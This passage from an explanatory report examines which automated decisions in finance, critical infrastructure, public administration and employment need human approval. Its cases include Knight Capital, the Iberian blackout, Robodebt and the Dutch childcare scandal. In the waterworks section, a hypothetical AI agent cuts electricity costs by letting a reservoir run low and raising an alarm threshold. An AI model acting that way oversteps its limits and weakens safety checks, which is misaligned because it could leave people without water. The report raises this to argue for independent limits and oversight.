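Unlike the right to review, the duty to give reasons applies even if the applicant doesn't challenge the refusal. Reasons help an applicant whose credit report includes someone else's debt, because she can have the report corrected and apply again. They are less helpful to an applicant on parental leave, because "insufficient income" would accurately describe her payslip and the lender need not consider a letter from her employer. European lenders could usefully copy the American practice of giving specific reasons with every refusal.

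### Insurance

The Consumer Credit Directive does not cover insurance, so people in the EU who are refused a policy by software must rely on the GDPR. Insurers can let software set most premiums, because customers can compare prices and auditors can check thousands of quotes for discrimination. But after a house burns down, the owner cannot buy cover for that loss from another insurer, and the insurer saves money by refusing the claim. A person should therefore read the file before the insurer refuses a substantial claim.

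### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $460 million because its software sent millions of unintended orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in its enforcement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

| Time | What happened |
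|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using an old trading function but leaves its code on the servers |
| 2005 | Knight moves the counter that told this function when an order was complete, and does not test the function again |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician installs new code but misses one of eight servers |
| 1 August, 8:01 to 9:30 | An internal system sends staff 97 e-mails that mention the error, and nobody acts on them |
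| 9:30 | The market opens, and the eighth server starts sending orders without stopping |
| The next 45 minutes | Staff look for the fault and remove the new code from the other seven servers, which spreads the problem to them |

Knight's system made more than four million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. If each approval took five seconds, Knight would have needed about 7,400 people working simultaneously. A person could have approved the 212 customer orders that triggered the trades, but this would not have helped because the orders had nothing wrong with them. The error arose later, when the software split each order into smaller ones and did not stop once it had bought or sold enough.

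A human on the loop did not help either. Senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring program relied entirely on people to spot problems. It did not display the limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. Growing at their average pace, these positions would have passed the $2 million limit in under a second.

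The SEC found that a written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation could have prevented the episode. A technician doing that check would have had plenty of time to compare the eight servers and could have seen exactly what was missing.

The Knight case also shows the limits of relying on liability. Knight itself bore a huge loss, far more than the $12 million it paid to settle the case (SEC, 2013), so it had a strong financial reason to be careful. But it had not foreseen this kind of failure. Less than a year earlier, it had lost nearly $7.5 million when a system traded on test data, and it had fixed only that system. The rule Knight broke requires brokers to have controls that stop erroneous orders before they reach the market.

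### Limits, kill functions and monitors

The EU's rules for algorithmic trading, in Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, combine automatic controls with human supervision. A firm's system must check each order against limits on price, value and volume before sending it. The firm must also limit how many messages it sends to a trading venue. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must disable the strategy until a designated employee switches it back on.

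Different limits stop different errors. Knight had a price limit on some orders, but it did not apply to the 212 orders, and it would not have stopped orders at ordinary prices anyway. A limit on repeated executions or on the firm's total position would have been more useful.

If the limits fail, the firm needs a kill function, which immediately cancels any or all of its unexecuted orders. A kill function cannot undo completed trades, so Knight would still have held everything it had already bought. Staff also need to know when they may use it. Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and its technicians tried to repair the software while it was still trading.

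The EU rules also require the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk controller to monitor trading in real time, using a system that raises alerts within five seconds. At Knight's average pace, a firm would build up about $12 million of unwanted positions in that time, so the automatic limits have to act first. The trader and risk controller's job is to notice unusual patterns that remain within the limits and decide whether trading should continue. Before a firm sends an order that the controls have blocked, its risk staff must check it and a designated person must authorise it.

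Automatic stops can also do harm. If many firms' limits stop them from buying while prices fall, prices may fall further. This is a good reason for trading venues to have their own ways to pause the market, but not for letting a faulty program continue.

### Blocking a suspected fraud

A bank has little time to stop a fraudulent payment. EU rules require instant payments in euros to arrive within ten seconds, and a fraudster can then quickly move the money on. The bank's software therefore has to block suspicious payments without waiting for a person to review them. But because fraud is rare, most of the payments it blocks may be genuine.

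Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its program blocks 80 of those and 400 genuine ones, so five out of six blocks are wrong. If the average fraud costs €2,000, the program prevents €160,000 of losses. The harm it does depends on how long the genuine payments stay blocked:

| | Reviewed within an hour | Reviewed after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per genuine payment | €5 | €500 |
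| Harm from all 400 | €2,000 | €200,000 |
| Fraud prevented minus this harm | €158,000 | –€40,000 |

Slow review makes a useful safeguard harmful, even when the program and its errors stay the same. To review all 480 blocks quickly, at ten minutes each, the bank would need ten full-time reviewers. Even if those reviewers wrongly released eight of the frauds, at a cost of €16,000, quick review would still be far better than slow review.

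The bank should review every card block without waiting for a complaint, because a customer who does not know the reason for a block cannot challenge it effectively. EU payment law normally requires the bank to tell her the reason, but the bank may withhold it if disclosure would compromise security or break another law, such as the rules against money laundering.

The reviewer needs to do more than ask the customer whether she made the payment, because fraudsters often persuade victims to send the money themselves and coach them on what to tell the bank. In the UK, a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud can delay an outgoing payment for up to four business days while it contacts the customer and makes enquiries.

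A bank should also block as little as possible. If it holds one transfer to an unknown account, the customer can still buy food and pay rent, but she can't if it freezes her whole account. The Dutch data protection authority's fine against Uber for automatic suspensions suggests that the GDPR may apply to temporary freezes too. Closing an account for fraud is rarely urgent once the bank has stopped the payments, so a person should make that decision after hearing the customer's side.

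### AI agents that trade and pay

An AI agent could research shares, place orders and move money without a person approving each step. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers, published its 2026 oversight report in December 2025. In it, FINRA warned that agents might act without human approval or exceed the authority a user meant to give them, and that their many steps can be hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, how to track what agents do and how to restrict them. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on managing AI risks in financial institutions, including the risks of agents.

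Both leave firms to decide which actions need approval. An agent that sets the price or size of orders with little human involvement probably already falls under the EU's algorithmic trading rules, so the firm must apply the limits and monitoring they require. If an agent pays a household's bills and the customer has to approve every payment, the customer would soon do so out of habit. The customer could instead approve each new recipient and set a monthly cap. The bank's system should enforce the cap so that the agent cannot change it. Firms should also require a second check before an agent installs trading software, since Knight's collapse began with an installation.

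### Which financial decisions need a person

| Decision | What the program may do | What a person should do |
|---|---|---|
| Granting a consumer loan | Approve it | Audit a sample, including loans that borrowers could not repay |
| Refusing a consumer loan | Refuse it where the law allows, with specific reasons | Review it promptly on request, and read a sample of uncontested refusals |
| Setting an insurance premium | Set it | Audit prices for errors and discrimination |
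| Refusing a substantial insurance claim | Gather and check information | Read the file and decide before the refusal takes effect |
| Sending a trading order | Send it within fixed limits | Set the limits and monitor trading |
| Installing or changing trading software | Run tests | Have a second person check it before trading starts |
| Stopping a faulty trading system | Stop it when it reaches a limit | Stop it earlier if something looks wrong, and authorise the restart |
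| Blocking a suspicious payment | Block it at once | Review every block within hours |
| Closing an account for fraud | Flag the account | Hear the customer and decide |
| Letting an agent make payments | Pay approved recipients up to a cap | Approve new recipients and any higher cap |

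## Power, water and other critical infrastructure

Engineers divided control of power systems between automatic equipment and people long before anyone thought of using AI in power stations. They based the division mainly on how long each action can wait. A protective relay measures current or voltage and opens a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second if the reading crosses a set limit, without anyone's approval. Control room operators make adjustments that can take minutes, such as asking a power station for more output. Managers and engineers authorise actions that can wait for hours or days, such as restarting a plant after a fault or changing a relay's limit.

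### The first half hour after a reactor fault

When instruments detect a dangerous condition in a nuclear reactor, the shutdown system inserts control rods into the core within seconds. This stops the chain reaction, but the fuel at first still gives off about 6% of the heat it produced at full power, so it needs cooling long afterwards. Designers have to show that automatic systems can keep the fuel cool for a set period even if the operators do nothing, which in many European countries is about 30 minutes. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to keep the core cool for 72 hours using gravity and natural circulation.

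The rule gives operators time to work out what has happened while alarms are sounding. It doesn't stop them from acting sooner and making things worse, as the operators did at Three Mile Island. Designers can reduce this risk by making a protective action run to completion once it has started, but operators then can't quickly cancel one that a faulty sensor has triggered.

### The Iberian blackout

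On 28 April 2025 the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost electricity, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts under EU law to investigate. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* reports the panel's conclusion that many interacting factors caused the collapse. None of the main causes it identified involved AI, but the case shows how little time people have to respond when a grid fails.

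The problem was high voltage. Part of the power in an alternating-current grid, called reactive power, sustains electric and magnetic fields and does no useful work. If too little equipment absorbs it, the voltage rises. Power plants and shunt reactors (large coils, unrelated to nuclear reactors) can absorb it. The timeline below draws on ENTSO-E's briefing slides, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), and on *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) by REE, which runs Spain's transmission grid.

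| Time | What happened | Who or what acted |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Power and voltage swing back and forth in two episodes | Operators connect more lines, cut exports and disconnect some shunt reactors |
| 12:22 to 12:32 | Voltage rises but stays within limits | Operators reconnect shunt reactors and ask a gas plant to start |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects 355 megawatts of generation | Automatic protection |
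| 12:33:16 to 12:33:18 | Plants producing another 1,655 megawatts disconnect | Automatic protection |
| 12:33:19 to 12:33:21 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco open | Automatic protection, while automatic load shedding cuts off customers |
| 12:33:24 | The Spanish grid collapses | Nobody can stop it |

Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. According to REE, Spain's grid fell out of sync with the rest of Europe 22.5 seconds after the Granada transformer disconnected. No operator could have assessed and approved each disconnection in that time.

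The operators made their last useful decisions in the ten minutes before 12:32. They had disconnected shunt reactors shortly before because the swings had made the voltage too low, and now they had to reconnect them by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of the shunt reactors' capacity was in use, and the operators could not connect the rest in time. REE had also looked for a power plant to help control the voltage, but the one it chose needed 90 minutes to start. The panel recommends switching shunt reactors automatically, which makes sense because engineers can write and test a simple rule for it beforehand.

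Automatic systems also failed to prevent the collapse. Load shedding, which cuts off customers when the grid's frequency drops, is meant for a shortage of generation. It worked as designed, but according to REE it pushed the voltage even higher. At least ten disconnections broke the applicable requirements, according to Digital Substation, and some plants disconnected instantly when they should have stayed connected through a brief surge. The relays were each protecting one plant's equipment, but together they helped bring down the grid. The lines to France did disconnect correctly, which kept the collapse from spreading.

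REE, which has an interest in who gets the blame, stresses in its report that many power plants absorbed less reactive power than they should have. The panel, which did not assign liability, also found such shortfalls, but it listed manual switching and Spain's high limit on grid voltage among the causes too. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, while some plants only had to stay connected up to that level.

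After the collapse, people spent hours starting power plants without an outside supply, building up small islands of electricity and joining them together. Several attempts failed, and voice communication broke down at some distribution companies and power plants. Portugal's grid was fully back at 12:22 a.m. and Spain's transmission grid at about 4 a.m., according to Power Magazine.

### What AI adds

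So far, most AI in these plants advises people. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025 with eight partner agencies, including those of Australia, Germany and the UK. The guidance covers AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. It describes models that spot early signs of a fault, predict when a machine will need maintenance and recommend settings to operators. Some local controllers also run small models to balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state. Grid companies use forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine to plan dispatch (which power stations run and when).

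People usually have time to correct bad advice. If a model underestimates tomorrow's demand, operators can bring in more generation during the day. False alarms are a more persistent problem. Suppose a model checks 10,000 pumps, ten of which are about to fail. If it flags nine of those ten and 1% of the healthy pumps, engineers receive about 109 alarms, about 100 of them false. The engineers may soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

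An AI agent with access to the control system leaves less time to correct mistakes. If told to cut a waterworks' electricity bill, it might reschedule the pumps, let a reservoir run low and raise an alarm threshold that interfered with the savings. Each step on its own might look reasonable to an operator, but together they could leave a town without enough water to fight a fire.

### Why a learned controller is harder to verify

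An engineer can write a relay's rule in one line, such as "open the breaker if the voltage stays above 440 kilovolts for one second". She can apply test voltages to the relay and check that it acts when it should. A learned controller gets its behaviour from data and may combine many readings at once. Twenty sensors that could each show only ten values would have 10²⁰ possible combinations, which would take about three million years to check at a million tests a second.

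Engineers can prove some properties of small learned models and test larger ones in simulations, but they can't simulate conditions that nobody has thought of. CISA warns that a model can become less accurate when the plant changes, and that engineers may be unable to find out why it made a decision. Language models can also give different answers to the same input, because developers usually build in some randomness.

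The Spanish plants' voltage relays followed far simpler rules than any learned controller, yet many had the wrong settings, so being able to verify a device helps little if nobody does it. Testing each relay separately would not have shown how hundreds of them would behave together. Grid operators therefore need to test how protection works across the whole system, whether or not it includes AI.

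### The AI Act and the CISA guidance

The AI Act's entry on critical infrastructure covers only AI intended as a safety component. According to recital 55, such components directly protect the infrastructure, people or property, but the infrastructure can function without them. The recital's examples are systems that monitor water pressure or control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. The recital excludes components used only for cybersecurity.

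A program that warns of dangerous pressure in a water main is therefore likely to be high-risk, and the oversight duties will apply from December 2027. The status of a dispatch program is less clear. A grid cannot function without dispatch, so a company could argue from the recital that the program is not a safety component, even if an error could black out a region. But the Act's definition also covers components whose failure endangers people, which suggests that a dispatch program is a safety component. A company should apply the oversight duties to any program whose failure could endanger people, rather than rely on the recital. Fixed limits and a competent operator on the loop may be enough to meet those duties.

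The CISA guidance is voluntary. It advises companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and says that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. Its more practical advice includes:

- setting thresholds at which a person must step in, and checking the AI against other sensors;
- keeping a way to return to conventional automation or manual control;
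- sending data out of the plant's network without giving the AI a permanent way in;
- logging the AI's decisions under an identity of its own;
- negotiating contracts that let the plant's operator switch off AI features.

The guidance does not specify which actions a person must approve or how long that person should have to decide. It also says problems with active AI control can escalate before operators notice them. Human approval is therefore a safeguard only for actions that can wait, and faster actions need limits that work without a person.

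### Fixed limits or approval of each action

Suppose an AI program at a waterworks adjusts the chlorine dose once a minute. An operator who had to approve every change would be asked to approve 1,440 a day, nearly all of them correct. She would probably soon approve them out of habit, like the software testers in Anthropic's experiment. The waterworks could instead set a minimum dose, a maximum dose and a maximum rate of change in a separate controller. A second device with its own chlorine sensor could stop the AI's dosing and switch to a simple backup if the chlorine level left the safe range.

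The limits and the shutdown device must be independent of the AI. If all three use the same sensor, one faulty reading can make them all fail. The AI must also be unable to change the limits, or an attacker who took control of it could remove them.

Fixed limits protect only against dangers that engineers have foreseen, and many machines can together cause harm while each stays within its own limits. Stopping can also be unsafe. A waterworks that shuts down because of one bad reading may leave a hospital without water, so engineers have to decide in advance what the safe state is.

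A more serious objection is that operators who never act lose the skill to take over. CISA lists this among the risks of AI and says that keeping people in the loop helps keep them trained. Restoring power after the Iberian blackout depended heavily on operators, but the problems included faulty communications, plants that would not start and solar power that operators could not control, so the case does not show that they lacked skill.

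Approving routine actions prepares an operator poorly for an emergency, however. After approving 1,440 doses, she hasn't calculated any herself. She would learn more from running the plant by hand for a few hours each month, with the fixed limits still active, and from rehearsing failures on a simulator. The panel on the blackout recommends realistic tests of starting plants without outside power, and joint restoration training, at least every three years. That interval may be enough for testing equipment, but it is a long gap for an individual operator. Licensed reactor operators in the United States must pass an operating test every year.

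### Which actions need prior authorisation

| Action | What may act without approval | What people should do |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting faulty equipment or shutting down a reactor | A verified protection system | Check its settings and test it regularly |
| Switching shunt reactors to control voltage | Automatic control with tested rules | Keep enough capacity in reserve and watch for unusual patterns |
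| Adjusting output, pumps or chemical doses | AI within fixed, independent limits | Set the limits, monitor the results and practise manual control |
| Predicting demand or maintenance needs | AI may make the prediction | Decide whether to take essential equipment out of service |
| Cutting off customers to save the grid | Automatic load shedding | Decide in advance whom to cut off first and whom to protect |
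| Cutting off a district when there is time to decide | Nothing | Authorise it before it happens |
| Releasing untreated sewage or opening a dam's gates | Only a fixed emergency rule | Authorise every other release |
| Changing control logic, or changing or bypassing a protection | Nothing | Have a second qualified person check it before it takes effect |
| Giving an AI model control of equipment, or updating such a model | Nothing | Test it away from the live plant, then authorise it |
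| Restarting after a serious fault | Nothing | Find the cause and authorise the restart |

Prior authorisation matters most for changes to many sites at once. A wrong setting at one pumping station may interrupt supply to a few streets, but if an agent copies it to 300 stations, there may be no working station nearby to make up the shortfall. The person who authorises such a change should see it work at one site first, then release it to the others in stages.

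Some irreversible actions are also urgent. If a flood is filling a reservoir faster than staff can respond, the gates may have to open without anyone's approval, even though the water will endanger people downstream. Engineers and public authorities should therefore approve the rule for opening the gates in advance, including the water level that opens them, how quickly they open and how people downstream are warned. An AI program may forecast the flood, but it should not be able to change that rule.

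## Public authorities, courts and employers

A person whose benefits the state cuts off cannot apply elsewhere, as a customer refused by one bank can. A public authority can also reclaim money she has already spent, or imprison her. It therefore owes her more than a decision that is probably right. She needs reasons she can dispute, an official who answers for the result, and a way to seek an exception if a rule fits her circumstances badly. An employer has less power, but it can end someone's income within hours, and a courier may find only one or two other delivery apps in her town.

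These are reasons to involve a person even where a program makes few errors, and whether or not people have a general right to a human decision. But they justify involving a person only if that person can do the job. Australia took its officials out of the calculation of benefit debts, while the Netherlands kept officials checking files, and both countries demanded money from people who did not owe it.

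### Robodebt

In 2015 Australia's government launched a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had been overpaid benefits. According to The New Daily (2023), it used "income averaging" to compare the income people had reported with tax office data. Benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, but the tax data often gave only a total for a longer period, so the program spread that total evenly across the fortnights.

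Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, her pay is A$1,000 a fortnight. The program assigns her A$1,000 of income in every fortnight for which she reported none, and issues a demand that she repay benefits. She reported her income correctly, but she may have to find payslips several years old to prove it.

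*Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for an official inquiry, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, or nearly A$2,000 each, often through private debt collectors. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* counts more than 500,000 victims. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* recounts that the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income in November 2019. In 2020 it settled a class action and cancelled every debt that relied on averaging.

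The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) explains that a compliance officer handled every investigation before the main, online phase of the Robodebt scheme began in 2016. In that phase, the Commission found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts", as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). Saving money was a weak reason to remove human review. If each case had taken an officer two hours, at a cost of A$120, reviewing all 433,000 cases would have cost about A$52 million, or 3% of the debts.

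IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who summed up the Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". A human alone would not have been enough, because an officer ordered to treat an average as proof would have sent the same demands. BTW Media notes that later versions of the scheme involved more staff, yet the averaging continued. The officer would also have needed permission to reject the average and time to ask an employer for the real figures.

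Appeals did not stop the scheme either. From 2017, tribunal members ruled in individual cases that an average could not prove a debt. The department applied those rulings only to the people who had appealed and kept sending notices to everyone else. The Commission also heard that officials had ignored serious questions about whether the scheme was legal. An authority that loses an appeal because its rule is wrong should have to suspend the rule as well as correct the appellant's file.

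The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a clear path to review, plain explanations of how automated decisions work, and publication of the rules so that independent experts can check them. A marker on a vulnerable person's file, for instance someone in a mental health crisis, could expire automatically, and the Commission wanted staff to contact the person before removing it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

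The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare, and they pay the rest. From 2012 it treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a form wrongly or paid too little of their share, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020). Having two nationalities was enough to arouse suspicion.

The penalty had little to do with the size of the mistake. A parent who received €10,000 but could not show that she had paid the last €300 of her own share might have to repay all of it. Tens of thousands of parents faced wrongful accusations and demands, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes one family whose debt grew from €30,000 to €170,000. Courts removed 3,104 children from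 affected families, although nobody can say how many would have stayed at home without the debts.

In this case, civil servants checked parents whom a risk model had selected, as NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reports from a study by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. Parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely to face such checks. Amnesty International found in 2021 that the model gave civil servants no reason for a high score, so they could not examine the grounds for suspecting a parent. In an investigation of one childcare agency, officials stopped payments to about 300 families without individual evidence against them and without an algorithm requiring it.

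Parliament's first inquiry concluded in 2020 that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had all played a part, according to Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). The highest administrative court had accepted the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019. The government resigned over the report. A second inquiry, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht*, blamed much of the misery on bad choices in designing and applying the law.

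Another reviewer would have changed little unless the law had let her reduce a demand to the €300 in dispute. She would also have needed to hear from the parent before the money stopped. Many parents never learned what they had done wrong.

Compensation has worked poorly. The state offered victims at least €30,000 each because this was quicker than studying every file. *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, 2026) reports that the newspaper NRC found at least 20,000 recipients were not victims. If so, the state spent at least €600 million on the wrong people while families who had lost children waited for help.

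### Judges with risk scores

After an arrest, an American judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial and on what conditions. Many courts give the judge a score that predicts whether the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new offence. Because the judge still makes the decision, an evaluation of the score should test whether it improves her decisions.

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai and colleagues (2020) report what they believe was the first randomised trial of algorithm-assisted decisions in a real criminal court. A judge in a Wisconsin county received the algorithm's scores and a recommendation in randomly selected cases, and neither in the others. In preliminary data covering about 1,900 arrests, seeing the scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. There were tentative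 signs that the scores made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores. They barely changed existing racial differences.

*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), a later analysis by much of the same team, estimated how well the algorithm would have done alone. The algorithm's recommendations did not make decisions on cash bail more accurate, and following them without the judge would have made those decisions worse. The results come from one county and one fairly simple scoring system, so they do not rule out that a better system would perform differently.

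Statewide studies found that judges respond to risk scores, but only temporarily. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that after Kentucky made risk assessment compulsory in bail decisions in 2011, judges released slightly more people, then gradually returned to their old habits. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that felony sentences became longer for people with high scores and shorter for those with low ones, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

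The Virginia study also found why judges departed from the scores. The scores rated young defendants as risky because they are more likely to reoffend, but judges were more lenient with them because they considered them less to blame. A test that measured only prediction would count this leniency as a mistake, although it is a judgement about what punishment is for.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court considered how far a judge may rely on a score. Eric Loomis received a six-year prison sentence after the judge referred to his high scores from COMPAS, a commercial program. Loomis argued that he could not check the score because the company kept its method secret, that the score described groups rather than him, and that it took his gender into account.

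The court rejected his appeal. It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records that went into the score, that gender made the prediction more accurate, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that contain a score must also warn that the method is secret, that the score relies on group data, and that there are doubts about its fairness to minorities.

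The court relied on the judge to correct for a score even though she could not see how it was calculated. The European Commission's experiment on discrimination suggests that a written warning is weak protection. The duty to give reasons independent of the score is stronger, because a higher court can examine those reasons. But a judge who has already seen the score may find reasons to match it. If courts use scores at all, they should disclose how the scores work, and judges should record their own view before seeing the score.

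### Closing a worker's account

The EU's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a platform worker's account or contract, or any decision that does equivalent harm. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, this rule has no exception for consent or for decisions necessary for a contract.

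A platform falls under the directive if it provides a service at least partly online at a customer's request, organises paid work by individuals as an essential part of that service, and uses automated monitoring or decision-making. The rule protects the self-employed as well as employees. The directive excludes services whose main purpose is sharing assets, such as renting out flats.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. The text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) forbids employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. The term covers software that uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce scores, classifications or recommendations that assist or replace human discretion and materially affect people. It excludes ordinary databases and calculators.

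| | Platform Work Directive | SB 947 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Anyone working through a platform | Employees of companies and public bodies |
| What a person must do | Make the decision | Corroborate it, if the employer relied primarily on software |
| What the worker receives | Written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and a reply within two weeks to a request for review | A notice with the decision and, on request, a description of her data, if the employer relied primarily on software |
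| Penalty | Data protection fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher | $500 per violation, with further remedies in court |
| Start | National laws due by 2 December 2026 | 1 July 2027 |

The directive does not yet help most couriers. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reports that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft by late November. A courier in Berlin therefore still has to rely on the GDPR and existing national law.

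The directive's wording also leaves gaps. Some self-employed people who sell services to consumers through a platform count as "business users", so they get neither the written reasons nor the review, though they keep the right to have a human make the decision. The directive protects staff who oversee and evaluate the software from punishment for overriding it, which should make reviewers less reluctant to contradict their employer. But it does not expressly extend that protection to employees who only decide on suspensions.

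Requiring a human to approve every suspension could delay urgent ones, and the directive has no express exception for emergencies. If a passenger reports at three in the morning that her driver has attacked her, the platform should block him at once, as a bank blocks a suspicious payment. A large platform can comply by keeping someone on duty all night, and most suspensions are for things like late deliveries or low ratings, which can wait until morning.

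California's law has a weaker test. An employer must have a person corroborate a decision only if it relied "primarily" on the software to make it. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* points out that the law does not define "primarily". But once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer has to prove that it did not rely primarily on it. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of a program that flags an employee for chronic absence. If the reviewer finds in her file that she was on protected leave, the employer cannot use the result.

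However, the law also lets the reviewer corroborate a result with the same data that produced it. If a faulty time clock recorded the absences, a manager who looks only at the clock's records will confirm the error. An employer that wants to avoid wrongful dismissals should consult a separate source, starting with the employee.

ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) reports that the law does not cover hiring and that gig workers were removed from it. A broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have covered both. He objected that it required notices even for harmless tools, as Elletson (2025) reports in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*. That was a fair criticism of the notices, but it does not explain why software may end a gig driver's work when it may not dismiss a clerk. Employees' protection is also limited, because they cannot sue under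 the new law alone and depend on the labour commissioner or a public prosecutor to enforce it. Lawyers expect some to try another state law that lets workers claim penalties.

### The use of force

Military rules are looser than either of these employment laws. The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target, so a commander who chooses the area, time and type of target may satisfy it while the weapon selects what to hit. This makes sense for a ship's defence against incoming missiles, where there are only seconds to respond and the targets are machines. It is much harder to justify for attacks on people, who may surrender or turn out to be civilians after the commander has chosen. Governments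 have discussed possible international rules in a UN expert group in Geneva, whose mandate ran up to a treaty review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so one state can block an agreement.

### Officials who are biased or inconsistent

Keeping humans in charge also harms some people. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that Colombians seeking asylum at the Miami immigration court had an 88% chance of success before one judge and 5% before another. Differences between the two judges' cases can hardly explain a gap that large. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018) estimated from New York bail cases that using an algorithm could have reduced the number of defendants jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

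The New York figure comes from a simulation, which required estimating how people whom judges had jailed would have behaved if released. The simulation also assumes that judges want only to predict behaviour, which the Virginia findings call into question. In the Wisconsin trial, the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge, so a simulated gain may not appear in another court with another tool.

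The asylum figures are harder to answer, because a program would at least treat two identical applicants alike. But Robodebt was consistent too, and it repeated one mistake across hundreds of thousands of people. Anyone can also detect inconsistency between judges by comparing their results, whereas a single program has no other decision-maker to compare it with.

An authority can reduce inconsistency without handing the decision to software. It can give several officials the same file from time to time, publish how far their decisions differ, and have a second official review unusual results. Once a judge has written down her own view, software could show her how colleagues decided similar cases. If officials still disagree widely on a question of fact that a program answers more accurately, the authority should let the program answer that question and leave the official to decide what follows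 from the answer.

### Where a person should decide

Whether a decision needs a human decision-maker should depend more on how much it takes from someone than on which office makes it. Canada's impact levels already follow this approach for federal decisions. An agency seldom needs an official to grant a benefit, but it does need one to reclaim it. Similarly, an employer may use software to sort job applications, where the law allows it, more readily than to dismiss someone, because losing an income is worse than losing a chance at a job.

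| Decision | What software may do | What a person should do |
|---|---|---|
| Granting a benefit or calculating it from verified data | Decide and give reasons | Hear objections and audit a sample |
| Choosing whom to investigate | Flag cases, with reasons | Check the selection for bias and add random cases |
| Stopping or reclaiming a benefit, or alleging fraud | Gather evidence | Hear the recipient and decide before any money is taken |
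| Releasing or detaining a defendant before trial | Offer a score whose method is public | Decide and give independent reasons |
| Sentencing | Find similar cases and suitable treatment programmes | Decide whether to imprison someone and for how long |
| Rejecting a job applicant | Sort applications where the law allows it | Read a sample of rejections and compare results between groups |
| Suspending a worker's account | Flag the account | Decide first, with staff on call for emergencies |
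| Disciplining or dismissing a worker | Gather records | Hear the worker, check a separate source and decide |
| Attacking people in war | Provide information | Choose the target and be able to call off the attack |
| Intercepting an incoming missile | Act within fixed limits | Set the limits, watch and be able to stop the system |
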